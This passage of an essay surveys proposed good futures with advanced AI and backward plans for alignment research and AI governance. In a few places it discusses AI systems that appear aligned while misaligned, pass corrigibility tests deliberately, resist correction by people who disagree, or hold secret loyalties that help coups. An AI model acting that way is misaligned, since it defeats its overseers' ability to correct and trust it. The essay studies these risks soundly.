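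The best-known semi-static target is coherent extrapolated volition, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI alignment. The AI would work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they want to be, and would act where those wishes agree. *Mapping Positive Visions* describes a design in which the AI needs strong agreement to do something and much less to refrain. If the AI finds no agreement, it should fail visibly instead of forcing a result, and a "Last Judge" could veto the outcome. Yudkowsky meant the procedure only as a start, to be replaced by whatever humanity wanted next.

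In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill gives a reason to prefer procedures to fixed values. An AI with a slightly wrong method of moral reasoning may notice and correct its mistakes, whereas an AI with slightly wrong values will probably try to preserve them. Developers therefore have more room for error if they give an AI a method. He doubts that companies will do this, because they want models whose moral judgments are predictable and uncontroversial. Letting an AI reason morally for itself also conflicts to some degree with corrigibility, since an AI that acts on its own moral conclusions has a reason to resist people who disagree with those conclusions.

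A superintelligence that acts on an extrapolation of human wishes would be the hardest of the proposed end states for people to recognise. A misaligned superintelligence could presumably appear aligned, and nobody can check in advance that the extrapolation matches what people would endorse. If the superintelligence were powerful enough to protect its goals, the end state would be very stable, but any mistake in those goals would persist too.

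*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a hopeful path. The first people to have a superhuman AI that follows their instructions realise how dangerous the situation is and declare a worldwide moratorium on building more such systems. They share the benefits to win over other governments, and enforce the moratorium with as little force as possible. Then they use their AI to solve value alignment and launch an autonomous superintelligence. The path runs through something like existential security, and is weakest before that launch, when someone ruthless could seize the AI and create a permanent dystopia. The route begins with a system that relies heavily on the people in charge and ends with one that doesn't, a trade that also appears in Dai's table.

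People with different values would first have to agree on whose wishes count. The survey mentions digital minds and animals as well as the humans now alive, and each choice would lead to a very different future. This end state requires current research to cover how to give an AI values, or a method of finding them, as well as how to keep it obedient.

### A lasting society of people and AIs

*What Success Might Look Like* argues that the target should be dynamic because human values are vague and keep changing. Its main character, Alice, runs a company that maintains a superintelligence called SuperMind. She can't follow the company's research, so Bob, a copy of SuperMind that works as her assistant, spends the night turning it into demonstrations she can understand, much as a driver understands what a car does without knowing how the engine works. Alice makes her decisions based on what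 Bob tells her the research will change in the world she knows.

For this to work, a human-led international institution must set core norms, including strict laws such as a ban on making dangerous pathogens, and developers must train nearly all powerful AIs to follow them. Many people must give the AIs feedback, some of it long after the event, so that an AI gains little by pleasing its user in the moment. AIs from different companies must check one another, and a few defectors must not be strong enough to bring down the system. Charlie, a human liaison officer, questions Bob every morning to keep Bob's values in contact with human approval, though he has no hope of catching a superintelligence in a lie.

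Because Bob chooses what Alice sees, she could easily mistake the appearance of control for real control. However, the sketch does offer a usable test, which is whether people can make an AI stop doing something it is firmly convinced they want, or can radically change its values. A society could run this test from time to time, although an AI that recognised it might deliberately pass it.

The author leaves out how the world gets there and assumes that other people have solved the technical and political problems. *Mapping Positive Visions* finds this gap in most of the proposals it covers. They describe an arrangement that might last once everyone had adjusted to it, but skip the years when AI is advancing, the new institutions don't exist yet and people are still competing for power.

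The arrangement also depends on people like Alice doing their work. She could neglect hers for a long time without consequences, but if everyone in her position did so, the system would eventually fail. History isn't very reassuring here. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud recalled the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet they mostly didn't share in the huge new source of wealth that arose. Kings, who had once held absolute power, ended up as figureheads, though neither group faced anything cleverer than other people.

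On 14 July 2025, Duvenaud and three colleagues held a workshop on this problem alongside ICML, a machine learning conference. Its announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, asked which good equilibria are stable, "if any". An equilibrium here is a state that nobody has both the power and a reason to upset. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, asked in his talk whether anyone can compete with "locusts", agents that use every resource to copy themselves as fast as possible. According to Schaeffer's (2025) notes, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, Carlsmith distinguished two disadvantages of being good. Making an AI safe can be slow and expensive, and good values themselves rule out some effective actions.

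Even a small disadvantage in growth matters if it persists. Suppose that locusts start with 1 per cent of all resources, and their holdings grow 1 per cent a year relative to everyone else's. They would catch up in about 460 years. So a society that wants to last must either stop locusts while they are few or find some advantage in cooperation that makes up for the difference.

Two other speakers disagreed about whether competition erodes welfare. Morgan MacInnes, who had studied the question with Allan Dafoe, said that rivalry between states can push them to harm the people they govern. Liam Patell replied with a model from evolutionary game theory in which a world of only two states has an equilibrium that preserves welfare. The result is narrow, but it shows that the answer can depend on the number of states, which current policy might influence.

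In the *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Duvenaud wrote that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected once AGI exists, and that the best plan still seemed to be to ask AI what to do and hope that property rights hold. This is one organiser's judgment of a day of talks, many of them under ten minutes long. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* records his regret that the organisers had not pressed speakers for more precise hypotheses. The workshop is therefore better evidence that few people have tried to describe a good stable state than that none exists. The question was still open in 2026, when *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* invited people to a third meeting in Berkeley and asked which good stable states humanity might hope to reach.

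Even if such a society lasted, people would have to agree on the AIs' place in it. MacAskill expects digital beings to greatly outnumber humans. If they could vote, they would soon decide everything. If humans owned them, and they turned out to have interests that matter morally, most of the population would be property. MacAskill told the 80,000 Hours podcast that although he is a moral philosopher, he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and AIs looks like.

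Some proposals in *Mapping Positive Visions* are meant to avoid the need for agreement. In a liberal pluralist future, groups live by their own ideals and anyone may leave, but somebody has to enforce the right to leave, and nobody can leave the enforcer's jurisdiction. In a "stratified utopia", people who care about family, parties and sacred places get Earth and its surroundings, and people who want to fill the cosmos with as much value as possible get the distant galaxies. Each side might get about 99 per cent of what it wants, as long as neither comes to want the other's part. In a "cosmic bargain", humanity accepts a limited share of the universe from more powerful AIs, but it's unclear why a superintelligence would keep a deal with a party that cannot threaten it.

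### Why survival may not be enough

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argued against leaving these questions to later generations and concentrating on humanity's survival. He treated the value of the future as the product of two factors, *surviving* and *flourishing*. Surviving is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, measured as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

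If the chance of survival is 80 per cent and a surviving future would be worth 10 per cent of the best possible one, the expected value is 8 per cent of the best. Making survival certain would raise this to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Raising the value of the surviving future from 10 to just 12.5 per cent would achieve as much as removing every threat to survival. The ratio of the gain from a perfect future to the gain from certain survival is *S*(1 − *F*) / ((1 − *S*)*F*), where *S* is the chance of survival and *F* is flourishing, the value of the surviving future as a share of the best. With survival at 95 per cent and flourishing at 5 per cent, the ratio is 361.

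The argument depends on the low figure for flourishing, which MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse defend by comparing a near-best future to an island that a ship is trying to reach. The crew will probably arrive if the island is large, if they navigate well, or if some of them can scout ahead in small boats. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the island is small. They model the value of the future as the product of how well people do on many separate matters, such as the treatment of digital minds and the use of space. A future that scores 80 per cent on each of ten matters has about 11 per cent of the possible value.

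The model's result depends heavily on the number of matters. With two hundred, each again at 80 per cent, it is about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* similarly argues that hundreds of factors would make work on flourishing astronomically more important than work on survival. MacAskill only puts the two "in the same ballpark", mainly because nobody knows whether people today can do much about flourishing. His caution seems justified, since a planner can change the model's result by a factor of a billion billion just by dividing the same problems more finely.

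MacAskill divides possible actions into two groups, keeping options open and steering. Keeping options open means delaying events that would force civilisation onto one path. Steering means making that path better if civilisation is going to be forced onto it anyway. For example, a treaty that postpones the settlement of other star systems keeps options open, while a rule for dividing them among countries or people is a form of steering.

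To keep options open, Forethought recommends preventing autocracy, slowing the intelligence explosion (a period of very rapid progress in which AI speeds up AI research), and attaching expiry dates to major laws. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law and constitution to lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent ones started five years later and took another four, and the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Steering includes designing the governance of whatever project builds superintelligence, deciding what rights AIs should have, and replacing voting systems that represent people poorly.

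Delay is safer only if the delayed decision will be better. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* doubts that anyone can predict the long-term effects of either approach. A space treaty signed now might prevent a much better one that superintelligence could help write. An expiry clause would answer part of this objection, but it wouldn't help with unforeseen effects of other actions. For example, someone might strengthen democracies that then settle space immediately.

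### Viatopia

Aiming for a near-best future invites the objection that the planner will impose her own ideal on everyone else. MacAskill takes this objection seriously in *Viatopia*, noting that writers since Plato have designed perfect societies that look dystopian to later readers. He expects any utopia designed today to look abhorrent to wiser descendants. But he also rejects the usual alternative, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering, of solving the most urgent problem and then the next. His reason is that many huge problems will arrive at once in the transition to superintelligence, and people will need some way to decide, for instance, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain time.

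His answer is viatopia, an intermediate state in which society is on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to contain. It is worth aiming at because good outcomes are easier to reach from it. Society can aim for viatopia without knowing its final destination, just as people lost in the wilderness can climb to higher ground and look around before they know where they should end up. The long reflection is one possible form of viatopia.

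To make the idea more concrete, MacAskill borrows the philosopher John Rawls's concept of "primary goods," things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. A society might have primary goods too. Forethought lists material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade and very low catastrophic risk. It adds conditions that help a society choose its direction: many futures remain possible, people are able and willing to reflect on their values, better arguments tend to win, and nobody can easily overturn the arrangements that make this possible. MacAskill calls the list provisional.

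A planner who works back from viatopia leaves open how people should finally live, which answers the crude form of the objection, but she still prescribes how they should decide. A community that takes its morality from scripture may see no merit in cultivating doubt about its values, and a ruling party may not want better arguments to win. The libertarian magazine Reason titled its article on MacAskill's earlier hope for a society whose moral views improve over time *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, identifying his goal with a particular political tradition. "Less partisan than a utopia" is therefore a fairer description of viatopia than "neutral".

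The definition also makes viatopia hard to recognise. Parents know that education keeps a teenager's options open because they have seen many teenagers grow up, but nobody has seen a civilisation reach a near-best future, so nobody knows which societies are on track for one. In practice people would check a society against the list, and the list could be wrong, since a society might be rich, peaceful and fond of debate and still be heading for a mediocre future.

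The arrangements must be firm enough to survive attempts to overturn them, yet loose enough to leave many futures possible. *Mapping Positive Visions* asks what would keep such a society from drifting into lock-in, an event after which some feature of the future is impossible or nearly impossible to change. MacAskill has left the details of the path for later essays, but some of the work can start before then. The survey found that better tools for forecasting, negotiating and checking agreements would help with nearly all the futures it covered, including viatopia.

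### A safe and permanent autocracy

To see how much these end states differ, suppose that in 2060 a single ruler commands every advanced AI system. The systems prevent wars and engineered plagues, keep everyone fed, and stop anyone who tries to remove him or build a rival AI. He has arranged for them to keep enforcing his laws forever after he dies.

Suppose a regime keeps the risk of extinction negligible forever, but humanity permanently loses its prospects under it. If a planner's end state is existential security in the narrow sense, with extinction as the only catastrophe, this regime achieves it. If she also counts a permanent loss of humanity's prospects as an existential catastrophe, the regime is itself an existential catastrophe. Convergence Analysis also rejects such a regime, but does so by adding a condition that rules out any end state that locks in a dystopian or even a mediocre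 future, "even if it is existentially secure".

The long reflection rules out the autocracy, at least if people's conclusions are supposed to affect what happens, because the ruler could fund philosophical work and ignore its conclusions.

Whether this society has aligned superintelligence depends on the meaning of "aligned". The ruler's systems do exactly what their user intends, so they are perfectly aligned in that common sense, but they almost certainly aren't aligned with the extrapolated wishes of humanity. Similarly, a human controls this society, which would satisfy a planner who worried only about AIs taking over. *What Success Might Look Like* requires more than human control, since its human-led institution begins from values that all the powerful countries can accept.

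Nearly every version of the autocracy fails to qualify as viatopia. The exception is one whose ruler happens to be steering towards a near-best future. That regime would meet the definition but violate several conditions on MacAskill's list. The list is the better guide for a planner here, because other people would struggle to tell a ruler who is steering well from one who merely believes he is.

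These verdicts affect what people should do now. A planner who cares only about preventing extinction can welcome a single authority that controls all advanced AI, since it simplifies enforcement, but someone working back from viatopia has to treat it as a danger. Forethought recommends a single leading project as one way to slow the intelligence explosion, but only if power within it is spread out. It draws on work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how AI could help a small group seize power. AI systems could be loyal to one leader instead of an institution, they could have secret loyalties, or a few people could have sole access to the most dangerous abilities. The proposed defences include training AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, buying military AI from several suppliers, and securing AI systems so well that even a company's senior executives have limited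 access.

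## Backward plans for technical alignment research

Some alignment researchers have worked back from end states like these to their daily research questions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, started from something close to a long reflection and explained its reasoning in an appeal for donations. MIRI (2017) took a desired outcome, asked how it would most likely come about, and repeated the question until it reached something people could do immediately.

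### MIRI's route through a limited AGI

The result was a chain of eight steps, given here from the end state to the present.

1. Humanity works out what the best long-run future is, taking all sentient beings into account, and brings it about.
2. Before that, it has a stable period in which to gain the knowledge and judgement to decide well.
3. Before the stable period, somebody ends the "acute risk period", the years in which AGI could cause an existential catastrophe.
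4. Ending the acute risk period takes some new technology that reduces the risk.
5. The likeliest way to get that technology soon enough is for AGI systems to do the science and engineering, working only on tasks that people set them.
6. This requires a "minimal aligned AGI", which is aligned and has no more ability than the tasks demand.
7. Building one requires a trustworthy and secretive project with a lead over its rivals, whose developers understand how each part of their system solves problems.
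8. For developers to have that understanding, leading researchers must deliberately steer towards designs that are easy to understand and align.

MIRI included the stable period in the chain because of time pressure. If AGI may well cause a catastrophe within a few decades, people have to respond in a hurry, and MIRI expected irreversible decisions about the long-term future to go disastrously wrong if made in a hurry. Working backward therefore let MIRI leave the largest questions for the stable period, namely what humanity should finally aim for and how to align a fully autonomous AGI. The first AGI only had to be safe enough for a small set of jobs.

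Some readers mistook the list for MIRI's own programme of work. Others read "minimal aligned" as "minimally aligned" and thought it meant that developers should do as little alignment work as possible. *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* corrected both mistakes. The list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well, and MIRI was working only on the last step, the search for designs that people can understand.

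That search led it to some abstract questions. Textbook models of decision-making put the agent outside the world it acts on, like a player at a chessboard, but a real AI is part of the world it reasons about and may contain processes that pursue goals of their own. MIRI's researchers studied how such an agent should choose, how it could model a world that includes itself, and how it could safely hand work to a successor. They hoped that answering these questions would help developers explain an AGI's thinking, much as security experts can explain why a well-built program has no unforeseen weaknesses.

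Nearly everything in the chain depends on the steering, because MIRI expected that most kinds of AGI could not be aligned afterwards without delays of several years. Yet MIRI could not do the steering itself. It needed the leading developers to prefer designs they could understand, but they built ever larger neural networks, which programmers train rather than write and whose workings they cannot explain in anything like the detail MIRI wanted. MIRI's method also made this weakness easy to overlook, because someone who asks only for the most likely route to success will get an answer no matter how unlikely that route is to succeed. MIRI called its chain a "mainline" scenario and thought that other people should pursue less likely ones, but it did not assign probabilities to any of them.

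Carlsmith objects to an earlier part of the chain, in which one project uses AGI for a decisive act that ends the danger. He argues that people who discuss such "pivotal acts" often assume the world is doomed without one, and that this talk can mislead people about what kind of improvements they need and how hard those are to achieve.

MIRI has since abandoned the second half of its chain. In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), MIRI's senior staff had already concluded that AGI would probably come sooner than they had thought. The December appeal raised about $2.5 million, including matching funds, and MIRI planned to hire around ten researchers in two years, mostly software engineers, to try new directions. In 2020 it announced that the research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Over the next two years it looked for more promising plans and supported its older research only on a smaller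 scale. Then ChatGPT made politicians more willing to discuss extinction, and in 2023 MIRI made policy its top objective, hoping that governments would agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

MIRI's desired end state has hardly changed. It still wants somebody to end the acute risk period so that humanity can take its time, but it now expects a treaty to achieve this, where it once expected a limited AGI to. Its leaders also think that people are not currently clever enough to solve alignment. According to the January 2024 strategy update that Carlsmith quotes, they want humanity to enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the enhanced people. MIRI has moved from proving theorems to persuading officials because it changed the intermediate steps of its plan.

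### Wentworth's route through abstraction

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, agreed with MIRI that people don't yet understand what an agent is, but he dropped many of MIRI's questions. *The Plan* (2021), which he wrote partly as a joke, lists four steps in forward order: sort out confusions about agency, build an AI that learns human values, "...", and "profit". But his reasons for starting with agency form a chain that runs backward.

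1. Before anyone builds an AGI that kills everybody, somebody builds one that has correctly learned human values and acts on them.
2. To do that, its builders must know what kind of thing human values are and how to find them in a person.
3. They therefore need a general account of agents and goals, one that could settle whether a bacterium has goals or whether a trained network contains smaller agents.
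4. To pick out an agent from its surroundings, or a goal within an agent, they need to know which parts of a system are real units and which facts about it sum up the rest. Wentworth calls this the problem of abstraction.
5. Researchers can start on that problem now, by proving theorems and testing them on ordinary physical systems and trained networks.

Wentworth gave this a better than even chance of working in time, with AGI most likely 10 to 15 years away.

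MIRI had studied agents that act on what they can prove, including agents that build successors and must prove them trustworthy. Wentworth thought nobody who wanted to understand agents in general would start there, since a bacterium doesn't prove anything. He would instead treat an agent that copies itself as the simplest model of evolution, add small copying errors, and compare the result with real organisms. He expected a general theory to be easier to find than a theory of one special kind of AI, because researchers could check it against data from biology, economics and machine learning.

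He also dropped a more obvious approach, in which an AI finds the part of the world that behaves like an agent, infers its goal and pursues that goal. He had tried a much simplified version on equations describing how *E. coli* moves in response to chemicals, looking for a simple probabilistic model hidden in them. The answer was extremely unstable because the mathematical definition left too much open. *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) concludes that people rely on further constraints when they see something as an agent. One of these is probably that an agent's beliefs are about things that exist around it.

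Ordinary engineering, in which people build something, test it and improve it, comes late in the plan. Longer glider flights will not take anyone to the moon, and Wentworth argued that researchers who can't yet recognise progress towards alignment will gain little from repeated trials. He would keep working on theory until AGI was 18 to 24 months away, then build the best system the theory allowed.

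#### What makes a concept natural

His standard example of a natural abstraction is gas in a box. Each collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their speeds, so after a short time even a superintelligence could predict only what follows from the energy of the gas, its volume and the number of molecules. A human, an alien and an AI would therefore all describe the gas by those three quantities. Wentworth thinks many other concepts, such as "tree", are natural in a similar way, so very different minds will arrive at them.

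Since 2023 he and his colleague David Lorell have worked with a mathematical version, called a natural latent. Suppose a system has two parts, *X*₁ and *X*₂. A variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions. The first is that anyone who knows Λ learns nothing more about one part by looking at the other:

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ)

The second condition is that either part alone is enough to work out Λ. For the two halves of a box of gas, temperature roughly meets both conditions. A thermometer in either half will measure it, and once the temperature is known, the motion of the molecules on the left gives no further information about the motion on the right. In practice both conditions hold only approximately, and handling approximation was the main advance over his earlier mathematics.

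An approximate goal does little harm if it is close to the right one in every situation. Let *U* be what people want and *V* the goal they give an AI, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. An AI that picks the best option according to *V* loses at most 2ε as measured by *U*, because *V* can overrate the chosen option by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε. A goal that is nearly right in familiar situations but badly wrong in another is dangerous, because an AI that searches hard for a high score tends to find the situation where the goal is wrong.

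Wentworth's example of a definition that withstands such pressure comes from information theory. Suppose an engineer ensures that the radio noise leaking from a device has no correlation with the secrets inside. A spy using more elaborate statistics may still extract them. But if the *mutual information* between the noise and the secrets is zero, no statistical method can recover anything about the secrets from the noise. Wentworth wants equally reliable definitions of "agent" and "value".

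#### A target that moved

*The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022) changed the chain's end state. Wentworth had assumed that AI should aim at human values, but a conversation with Yudkowsky led him to take corrigibility seriously as a target for the first superhuman systems. He now wanted to find out which targets an AI's own concepts could express, such as human values, corrigibility or doing what the user means.

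Wentworth's daily research stayed the same, because he works on what he calls robust bottlenecks, problems that stand in the way of many different plans. Someone trying to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940, for example, could not have known which design would work, but any design would have required quick prototypes and a way to see the electric fields in the materials. Wentworth works backward along several routes and chooses the problems they share. He thinks these problems are also likely to lie on routes nobody has thought of, including the one that events actually follow.

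The 2023 version ends with a procedure called "retargeting the search". Researchers would find the process inside a trained AI that searches for ways to achieve a goal, along with the AI's own concept of something worth aiming at. They would then write that concept into the search process as its goal.

The plan depends mostly on the AI having a usable concept of the right target. A reader of *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) objected that love, humour and perhaps consciousness may be natural concepts only for minds built like human ones. How people would revise their values after long thought may also depend on how human minds are built. Evidence about gases and trees does not resolve this objection, and Wentworth himself considers it an empirical question which targets an AI can express.

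Practical results have been mixed. In 2022 Wentworth and another researcher tried and failed to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world, but a test on a small image-generating network worked well. In late 2023 and early 2024 Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months on an image editor meant to let users change things like the position of one person's head. It did not work very well, and *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024) calls the project "a pretty major mistake" because it taught them so little. Wentworth had expected the whole field to agree on its questions and tools within about five years of 2021. By the end of 2024 he had largely given up on that and put the chance of a good outcome below 50 per cent. A year later he and Lorell were looking for their next way to make progress. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the equivalent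 of one to ten people work on the agenda full time.

With so few people, it matters which steps they can carry out themselves. In the comments on *The Plan − 2022 Update*, Wentworth warned against plans for a "we" that will never follow them. He allows a plan to rely on his own actions and on things other people will predictably do anyway. MIRI's demand that leading developers choose understandable designs fails this test, although MIRI presented it as a condition for success and never claimed it could bring this about alone.

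### Orthogonal's route through a mathematical goal

Orthogonal, a small research organisation founded in 2023, stayed closer to MIRI's outlook. It doubted that anyone could align the kind of AI that companies were building, and proposed designing a different kind with alignment in mind from the start.

1. The world gets through the acute risk period because a superintelligent AI pursues a goal that leads to good outcomes.
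2. People must choose that goal before the AI becomes powerful, since they will not control it afterwards.
3. They need two things jointly: a goal that stays good however capably the AI pursues it, and an AI that accepts such a goal as input and acts on it.
4. The goal must consist entirely of mathematics, because an AI may reinterpret words and human concepts as it learns.
5. Researchers can now write down a candidate goal and study what sort of AI could pursue it.

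Orthogonal's candidate was the "question-answer counterfactual interval", or QACI. In outline, a researcher receives a question as a computer file, thinks for a fixed time and saves her answer in another file. The AI's goal is then defined mathematically in terms of what she would have written if the first file had contained a different question. In these hypothetical cases she can pass work on to further hypothetical versions of herself, which in effect gives her a very long time to reflect on what the AI should do, although the reflection is only defined and never carried out.

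Working backward let Orthogonal rule out some research questions. It did not study what form human values take, which Wentworth regards as a central question, because the hypothetical researcher could work that out. It also did not study GPT-4's goals, because GPT-4 was not the kind of AI in its plan. It considered much of the work on steering the internals of existing systems harmful to publish.

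The difficult part is building an AI that would accept the goal. With unlimited computing power, one could in principle evaluate the definition by searching through mathematical descriptions of the universe for those that contain the researcher's files. A real AI would have to estimate the result. Nobody has shown how to build one that would, or how to ensure its estimates are good by the time it can act on them irreversibly. A flaw in the definition would be just as serious, because the plan deliberately gives up the chance to correct the AI later.

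Orthogonal thought its chance of success was below 50%, and perhaps below 10%. It hoped that once it had a design, the large AI companies might merge and help build it. QACI is still a proposal, the design does not exist, and the companies are still competitors.

### Carlsmith's three capacities

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith works back to capacities that a civilisation would need whatever kind of AI it builds.

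1. Humanity keeps control of AI. It either gains the main benefits of superintelligence, which Carlsmith calls "victory", or gives some of them up, which he calls "costly non-failure".
2. Until then, every developer's most powerful AI must stay within that developer's safety range, meaning the levels of ability it can develop and use safely.
3. This takes three capacities. *Safety progress* widens the range, *risk evaluation* shows where its edge is, and *capability restraint* keeps developers from crossing the edge.
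4. Improving these capacities takes labour, from people and AI systems now, and later perhaps from more advanced AI or from people with enhanced minds.
5. Planners can therefore aim at waystations, intermediate states from which the rest of the way is easier, and start work on those.

Carlsmith compares the situation to exploring a dark cave where slime on parts of the floor gives off poison gas when touched. A heat lamp removes the slime safely, a torch shows where it is, and the explorers must be able to stand still until they have cleared the way. His possible waystations include a worldwide pause, AI systems that do alignment research, whole brain emulation (a working copy of a human brain on a computer), a large advance in understanding how AI systems work internally, and a stand-off in which rival powers sabotage each other's dangerous projects.

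He separates the difficulty of alignment, which nobody can choose, from how well people respond to it. The overall chance of success is a sum over the possible levels of difficulty:

P(success) = Σ P(difficulty *d*) × P(success | *d*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment has a 40 per cent chance of being easy, a 40 per cent chance of being moderately hard and a 20 per cent chance of being extremely hard. If humanity's chances of success in these cases are 95, 50 and 5 per cent, its overall chance is 59 per cent. A project that adds 10 percentage points in the moderate case raises the total by 4 points. A project aimed at the extreme case would have to add 20 points there to do as much good.

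This is why Carlsmith does not demand safety in every conceivable case. People who insist on provably safe AI may neglect easier measures that would help in more likely cases. Someone who plans for a world where any old phone could run a hostile superintelligence may end up recommending very coercive government. Carlsmith still wants work on the hard cases, and it disturbs him that so many approaches amount to accepting death if the problem turns out to be hard. Because his end state allows for costly non-failure, a better way to verify a pause can contribute as much as a better way to train an AI.

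With several developers, safety depends most on restraint. Even if a careful company widens its own safety range and measures it well, a careless rival can still build something that neither controls. Carlsmith lists influences that could restrain the rival, including limits on computing power, agreements and enforcement, but the framework does not show that they would be strong enough.

It also leaves a planner with much to decide. Nearly everyone favours safety progress and better evaluation, and the waystations can compete. For example, a pause that starts early may delay the AI systems that were supposed to do alignment research. Carlsmith acknowledges that each waystation needs its own route onward, and that AI labour may do little for a pause if the obstacle is political will. He also doubts that enhanced people would be safe merely because their motives are human, a doubt that applies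 directly to MIRI's present strategy. He argues that ordinary people seldom get a realistic chance to seize power, so they have not shown that they would refuse it.

### What language models have changed

The four chains differ in how much they require of an AI that does not yet exist.

| Chain | What the future AI must be like | What people must know about its workings |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | An agent that takes a mathematical goal as input | The whole design, before anyone runs it |
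| MIRI in 2017 | Limited in ability and built for set tasks | What each part does, throughout development |
| Wentworth | A trained system with natural concepts and, for retargeting, a distinct search process | How to translate its concepts after training |
| Carlsmith | Any AI that developers can evaluate and hold back | Enough to judge whether going further is safe |

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have challenged the first two the most. Companies train them on enormous amounts of text and examine the result afterwards, so nobody specifies how they solve problems. Users direct them in ordinary language. Training on such varied text also produces many abilities at once, so a developer who wants help with one engineering task gets a system that can also write computer code and argue about politics. This is far from the minimal AGI that MIRI had in mind. MIRI's claim that people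 cannot safely rely on systems they don't understand could still be true. If it is, the success of language models is bad news, and halting AI development looks more attractive than proving more theorems.

The evidence on Wentworth's agenda is mixed. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which Shallow Review lists as related research, argues that networks trained on different data, including images and text, represent the world more similarly as they become more capable. This supports the idea of natural concepts, at least for things like trees. The idea that networks contain a distinct search process is more doubtful. Models that reason at length do part of their searching in the text they write, so a researcher may find no single place inside the network to insert a goal. Wentworth raised a related problem in the comments on *The Plan − 2024 Update*. If a large system in effect simulates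 a whole society of speakers, findings about a single smaller model may still be true but no longer show what the system will do in the world.

He also thinks researchers are wrong to concentrate on language models. He cares about physical people and dogs, and thinks patterns in pictures relate to them more simply than patterns in words do. Several readers disagreed. One replied that an image is a messy grid of coloured dots, whereas text is already expressed in the concepts people use. Another thought the general laws of how networks learn should be much the same for both.

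Time has become a problem for every plan that puts theory first. At the end of 2024, Wentworth described two possibilities. If the excitement about the new reasoning models was overblown, AGI was probably about ten years away, and he expected an "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding, within about a year. If the excitement was justified, AI might begin to improve itself in two to three years, and any good outcome would probably require AI systems to do much of the alignment research. He leaned towards the first possibility, but the AI winter he expected has not happened.

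Even in the second case he would keep working on theory until late, because he thinks people's understanding limits what they can delegate. He compares them to a client in a comedy sketch who orders seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. A better expert would be little help to that client. Carlsmith is more hopeful about AI labour, and his chain can use language models as they are.

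Its weak point is the step from today's systems to much stronger ones. Soares argued in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) that most research plans neglect what he calls the sharp left turn, when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its alignment does not. If he is right, developers could measure their safety range correctly for years and then find the measurement useless when they most need it. If abilities grow more evenly, developers have a chance to correct the estimate with each generation of AI before they build the next.

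## Backward plans for AI governance

Plans for AI governance start from the problem that alignment research alone cannot restrain a careless rival. Planners first ask what laws, treaties and institutions would keep the world safe, and then who could create them.

Convergence Analysis wants everyone who works on AI governance to have a theory of victory, a term borrowed from warfare, and to state it. In AI governance, the end state is existential security, and the strategy for reaching it must be plausible and give people something to act on. That rules out persuading every AI company to stop voluntarily and at once, which is implausible, and hoping that AI progress hits an unforeseen technical barrier, which might save everyone but gives people nothing to do.

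One argument for planning backward is that people usually find it easier to bring about one outcome than to avoid several. A new chess player can memorise an answer to each opening trap, or she can learn the London System, an arrangement of pieces that she can set up without thinking much about her opponent's moves. The other argument is that dealing with threats one at a time may produce an incoherent plan, in which reducing one threat makes another worse. For instance, putting all advanced AI in a single government project to keep it from terrorists makes it easier for officials to seize power.

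The chess argument is the weaker of the two. Players trust the London System because people have tested it in many games, but nobody has tested a theory of victory for AI. Existential security is also defined by what doesn't happen, so a planner still has to check each threat to find out whether her end state is secure. Planning backward therefore doesn't save her much work.

### Planning for several futures

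Convergence Analysis also requires a theory of victory to hold up across all plausible scenarios, because forecasts about AI have been poor. In an earlier post on scenario planning, Convergence Analysis described a tournament in which AI experts and skilled general forecasters debated existential risks for months, yet their views on AI didn't converge. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, the forecasting site Metaculus only narrowly beat chance. A theory of victory may therefore have to be a set of conditionals, with a different end state and route depending on how hard alignment turns out to be.

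Nobody can check a strategy against every scenario. Three possible dates for AGI and three levels of difficulty for alignment make nine combinations, which a person can think through. Hua and Belfield, who studied how well European competition law would work as AI develops, arrived at 486 combinations and had to consider most of the variables separately. Kilian and colleagues used 14 variables and got more than 15 million combinations. They surveyed experts and used a computer to pick out four clusters, but this relies again on expert forecasts, which scenario planning was supposed to make less important.

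Planners can't simply consider each variable separately, because the variables interact. For example, whether AGI in five years is worse than AGI in twenty depends partly on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, people might prefer to have the benefits sooner. In practice, a "robust" theory of victory is one that a planner has checked against the few futures she considered most important.

### Three theories of victory

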